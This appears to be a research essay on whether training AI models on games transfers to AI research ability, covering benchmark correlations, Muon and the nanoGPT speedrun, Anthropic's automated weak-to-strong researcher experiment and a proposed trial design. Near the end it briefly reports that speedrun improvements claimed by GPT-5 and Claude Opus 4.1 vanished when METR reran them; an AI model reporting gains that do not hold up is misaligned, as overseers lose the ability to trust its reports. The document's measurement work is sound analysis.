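Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. Scores look much the same either way. If the deep explanation is right, a developer who raised the underlying ability by training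 on games would also get a model that is better at research, whereas under the contingent explanation the model would mostly get better at games.

Epoch AI's data contain a little evidence for the contingent explanation. The main component captures about half of the variation in scores, and BALROG's games and WeirdML's machine-learning problems have almost the same weight in it (0.27 and 0.26). A smaller second component separates models that are good at operating software from those that are good at images and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. But this component was only borderline statistically significant.

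Training experiments are more informative than correlations across models, because they change one thing and measure what follows. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA scores and general capability across chat models. But after Centaur was trained on human choices, its TruthfulQA score rose and its overall performance did not change, although the correlation would suggest that both would rise.

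The correlations also come almost entirely from language models, which their developers intend to be general. AlphaZero would score near the top in chess but couldn't attempt most of the other tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field. If researchers included many such programs in the table, the correlation between game-playing and research ability would be much lower.

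### Two ways to divide up general intelligence

Scores for separate faculties might predict research ability better than one general score. Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would compare an AI system with a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and produce a profile of its strengths and weaknesses.

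Some parts of this framework resemble abilities that research agents lack. Metacognition includes noticing one's own errors, executive functions include switching to a different approach, and problem solving includes devising new hypotheses and experiments. A profile might therefore help explain why an agent persists with a bad idea. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks, and that profiles cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do.

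Comparing AI with ordinary adults is also a poor test of expert ability. A system could be better than 99% of them at designing experiments and still be worse than nearly every professional AI researcher, because a representative sample of adults would include few or no AI researchers. The profile could reveal a serious weakness in a system, but even a perfect profile would not show that the system could accelerate AI research.

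*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a single overall score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten areas worth 10% each, based on a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Theory of mind is one of five abilities under reasoning, so even a complete failure at it would have little effect on the total.

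Weighting abilities equally suits a definition of broad ability, but it makes the total score a poor guide to how close an intelligence explosion is. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 10 came from seeing and hearing, which add little to most AI research, and 7 came from reasoning, which adds a lot. A system could approach 100% without becoming much better at research, or automate a great deal of research while scoring zero for hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation.

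The separate scores are more useful. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. This could seriously handicap an agent on a weeks-long research project, though the agent can partly make up for it by keeping notes in files. Neither framework shows which weaknesses would stop an intelligence explosion and which AI systems could work around.

### How the correlations can mislead

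Epoch AI warns that exposure to the same or similar questions in training could inflate models' scores, particularly on MATH Level 5, a widely used set of hard mathematics problems. If some developers' training data include leaked questions from both a game test and a research test, their models will do well on both, and the correlation between the scores will look stronger than it is. If only the game test leaked, the correlation may look weaker.

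Settings and harnesses can matter as much as the model. When Liu, Feng and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering, its overall score rose from 28.3% to 69.8%. At 28.3%, it would have ranked below several models small enough to run on a single computer. For the ECI, Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each test, which reduces the risk of judging a model by bad settings. But if one company provides a better harness for games and another for coding, a comparison of their models partly measures the harnesses.

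The 25 models in *Game2Real-Bench* are also not fully independent. Nine are versions of Qwen, and models from one family share much of their design and training data. With 25 independent models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.91. If the 25 provided only as much information as 10 independent models, the interval would be about 0.34 to 0.95. Researchers could check how much any one family affects the correlation by leaving out each family in turn.

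Including old models makes scores on almost any two tests correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, and 0.68 between tests from different categories such as mathematics and coding, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. METR's results, for instance, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and any reasonable test would rank the newer model higher. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be more informative, but few such models have been tested directly on research ability. Scores also become less informative when a test is too easy. The best models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with their developers' own settings, so those scores can no longer be used to tell which of them is the better researcher.

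Training aimed at a test may be the most serious problem, because it can break a correlation that used to hold. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI. If it scored 70%, which is typical of a model with an ECI of about 149, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had a real talent for such puzzles or its developer had trained it on thousands of them.

Game scores are especially likely to become worse predictors of research ability. Developers can turn any task that a program can grade into a training environment (METR, 2026). Research judgement is much harder to grade, so developers can keep raising game scores after progress in research judgement has slowed. Anyone who relied on the old correlation would then overestimate how good the new models were at research.

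## How can researchers judge a particular project?

To judge whether a particular project, such as a new way of training on strategy games, improves AI research, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The difference, called the project's counterfactual contribution, can be much smaller than its visible success. Researchers can't determine this contribution from correlations across many models.

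A project's value depends a lot on how much sooner it produces a result than someone else would have. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of training AI models by 10%, and another group would have found it two years later. If companies spend $10 billion a year on training, the project saves them $2 billion, however long they use the method.

### Would someone else have done it?

Muon is a useful example because it began in a small contest and was later used to train large language models. It is an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Adam, the standard optimizer for over a decade, ignores how the weights are arranged. Muon treats a layer's weights as a grid of numbers, which lets it take larger steps without making training unstable, according to Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Keller Jordan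 and others created it for the contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, where it cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 (Cunningham and Shetty, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, 2026). The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it.

Muon's counterfactual contribution could be close to zero, because developers might have got much the same benefit from another optimizer. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimizers. Muon and two others that use the grid structure, Soap and Kron, each trained small models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, a common version of Adam. Soap and Kron overtook Muon when the models had a lot of training data for their size.

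But a good method has no effect until people use it. Michael Crawshaw, who studies optimizers, told the Simons Foundation that ten years of attempts to replace Adam had produced a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Muon had a public record of winning under fixed rules, which probably encouraged companies to try it. Its main contribution may have been to make the switch from Adam happen sooner, though nobody can observe when it would otherwise have happened.

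Separate contributions also don't add up to the total. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples from a tree on which AI agents can reach only the low branches. Suppose half the apples are low. People working alone would pick 60% of the apples, and agents working alone would pick 80% of the low ones, which is 40% of the total. Together they pick 76%, because they often go for the same apples. The agents could have picked 40% by themselves, but their counterfactual contribution is only 16 percentage points, because people would have picked 60% without them.

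### Where algorithmic progress came from

Researchers can test how much a past change mattered by removing it from a modern training recipe and measuring how much more computing power the model then needs to perform as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models. An earlier study had estimated that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes tested gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so their benefits must overlap.

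Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they could explain to two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older network design, to transformers. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide computing power between larger models and more training data. The benefits of both grow with computing power. The researchers estimate that, at the scale of 2023, the two together made training about 1,300 times as efficient, which is 88% of the explained progress on a logarithmic scale.

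Neither change came from games. But the study covers only pretraining, while game research contributed mainly to reinforcement learning, which comes later. A breakdown of the later stages would be a fairer test of game research, but companies publish too little about them for reliable estimates, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Even for pretraining, the breakdown is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attribute more of the progress to data. In their small models, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares Llama 2 70B with the later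 GPT-4.5 on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. Its figures imply that more computing power multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 18, while algorithmic progress shared between companies doubled them. If most gains come from data, computing power and a few ideas, a typical project on algorithms contributes very little, whether or not it involves games.

Small experiments can also make an exceptional idea look ordinary. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold in the smallest comparison Epoch AI cites and 26-fold with 30 times as much computing power. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different algorithms.

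### The nanoGPT speedrun as a public record

Contestants in the main nanoGPT speedrun race to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Every record comes with its code and a description, so METR (2026) could classify where the ideas came from. The last column below converts METR's figures to a logarithmic scale.

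| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Approximate share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 times | 14% |

Muon alone accounts for about half of the progress in the last row. One of the adapted ideas, a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer vision network, cut the time by 8%. A useful idea from game research could be adapted and its effect measured in the same way, but none of the ideas METR describes came from games. This is only weak evidence against game research, because the contest involves learning to predict text, without reinforcement learning.

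The record leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how much work each success took. But it includes some ideas that a search of published papers would miss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the later improvements had not appeared anywhere else.

Researchers can trace an AI agent's ideas in even more detail. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents working on a version of the contest that counts training steps. The company recorded when an idea first appeared in a source the agent could see, when the agent decided to pursue it and when the agent first ran it. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Its methods included Contra-Muon, a human invention that it found in a public code repository after the researchers restarted the agent. When the agents had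 to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline. Their contribution was therefore to tune and combine methods that people had invented.

Researchers can also value a contribution by estimating what it would cost to replace. METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two contestants that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, matching Muon's 21% improvement with small ones would cost about $58,000. But many of those small improvements might help only this tiny model, whereas Muon also worked in much larger ones.

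Even Muon's advantage seems to shrink outside the contest. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the speed-up from the best optimizers fell from 1.4 times in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports slightly better results, with Muon needing 10–15% less training data than AdamW in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

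Faster pretraining may not produce a better model in the end. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained models with the optimizers Muon and AdamW, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a specific task). Muon always did better in pretraining, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less of what they already knew. This reversal took 320 tokens per parameter in the smallest models and only 10 in the largest. Even the largest had just 600 million parameters, so the result may not apply to commercial models. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying of new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns". Speedruns are good evidence of how fast an optimizer trains a model, but they don't measure what the model can learn afterwards.

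### A large gain that did not carry over

An experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026 is a stronger warning about small proxies. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. This is a small-scale version of a problem in AI safety, how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was

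gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

where the best possible score is the one the student reaches after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the gap recovered is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also recovered 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, neither of which they had used to develop it. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

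The production test was limited. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the idea tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in their fuller report, identify it as one that recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the method that recovered 0.97 might have done better. They also suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the larger model. The result shows that a very large gain on small models may not carry over, but not that the agents' work is useless at full scale.

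Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* later reported more encouraging results. Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The best methods still worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A proxy can therefore be useful if researchers check its results in this way. This check matters even more for games, because Go differs from AI research much more than a small language model differs from a large one.

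### Designing a decisive trial

Existing transfer studies tested mathematics and coding but not research. Models also sometimes improve even when their rewards are random. In a decisive trial, researchers would train copies of one model in three ways, then test every copy on the same held-out AI research tasks.

| Training | Rewards | What a comparison with the first row would show |
|---|---|---|
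| Games | For playing well | – |
| The same games | Random | Whether feedback from the games matters |
| Coding problems | For passing automatic tests | Whether games are the better use of computing power |

The comparison includes a copy trained on coding because a company that didn't train its model on games would train it on something else. If games raised success at research by 5 points and coding raised it by 8, the model trained on games would score 3 points lower than the one trained on coding.

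Each kind of training should get the same computing power and tuning effort. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that adjusting one setting could make a widely used AdamW baseline twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline can make a competing method look better than it is. The research tasks should be new and unpublished, and should include choosing questions, abandoning bad ideas and judging results. If people have to grade the work, they shouldn't know which copy produced it.

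To calculate how many tasks the trial needs, let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of two copies. The number of tasks for each copy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 33% to 38%, the expression in square brackets is 0.457 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is roughly 1,400.

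| Success rate rises from 33% to | Tasks needed for each copy |
|---|---|
| 35% | 8,800 |
| 38% | 1,400 |
| 43% | 370 |
| 53% | 90 |

A five-point rise would be worth detecting. OpenAI's agents improved by 23 points in seven months on tasks that take a person two to four hours. At that pace, a five-point rise takes about six weeks.

The trial would cost about $13 million in model credit, plus the graders' pay. This assumes that three copies each attempt 1,400 tasks, for 4,200 attempts in total, and that each attempt gets the $3,000 in credit that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each project. The trial would also need far more tasks than the 228 in METR's collection. Shorter tasks would cost less but would reveal less about judgement.

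Several changes would reduce the number of tasks needed. Because all the copies attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare them task by task. If two copies' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 720 tasks are enough. METR notes that grading quality on a continuous scale can also detect differences with fewer observations than pass-or-fail marks. A large AI company could avoid writing most of the tasks by randomly assigning its researchers' real requests to different copies, although each request would then usually go to only one copy.

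Testing on more tasks can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose chance differences between runs of the same training give scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance even if the researchers tested the copies on a million tasks. With five runs of each kind of training, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about 1.3 points. The researchers should also retest any winner on new tasks. The speedrun improvements claimed by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran them.

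This trial measures only skill transfer. If a game project's main product is a new algorithm, researchers should use it to train a general model and compare that model with one trained using the best existing algorithm. A project could fail the skill-transfer trial but pass this one, as AlphaZero might have.

### Sub-problems or direct work?

The best argument for working directly on general systems is that researchers already know what research agents do badly. A developer can train an agent on research itself, so any improvement is in the ability that matters. Agents also produce material for this training because, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out, they record the failed experiments that scientists seldom publish. And if the most important ideas show their full value only in large models, years of work on small problems could miss them.

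The best argument for sub-problems is that they let researchers try many ideas with few resources and quickly find out which ones work. No reliable automatic judge of research exists yet, so direct training lacks the clear feedback that a game provides. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports the OpenAI co-founder's view that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research would follow. If Sutskever is right, ways of testing ideas with few resources will become more valuable. A small university group may also make more of a difference on a neglected problem than on one that already occupies thousands of company researchers.

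The speedrun is cheap to run and has a clear score, like a game, but it is also a small version of real AI development. A game needs a different justification, such as teaching an agent when to abandon a plan. Direct work looks like the better choice for a company that can train agents on real research, unless a trial shows that games work better. A group with a few chips could reasonably bet on a game aimed at a known weakness, provided it tests early whether the skill carries over to research.

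### When a contribution counts as a cost

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers an acceleration in AI progress. For someone who fears this acceleration, a project that raises success at AI research by five points removes about six weeks of preparation time. The counterfactual question matters just as much on this view, because if another group would publish the same method a month later, abandoning the project would gain only a month.

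People who hope for opposite results also need different evidence. A developer mainly wants to avoid paying for training that doesn't work, while someone worried about an intelligence explosion mainly wants to avoid missing a real effect. The trial described above would miss a five-point rise one time in five. Reducing that to one time in twenty would take about 2,400 tasks for each copy instead of 1,400.

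Some projects could appeal to both developers and people worried about an intelligence explosion. A game that measured research ability without improving it, for example, could help people see that one was getting closer. Anthropic's agents were working on safety, which a worried person might welcome, but skill at running experiments also helps make AI more capable. The trial could score safety and capability research separately to see which benefits more. If game training raised success at capability research by five points and at safety research by one, a developer might want to expand the project and a worried person might want to stop it, even if they agreed on the results.
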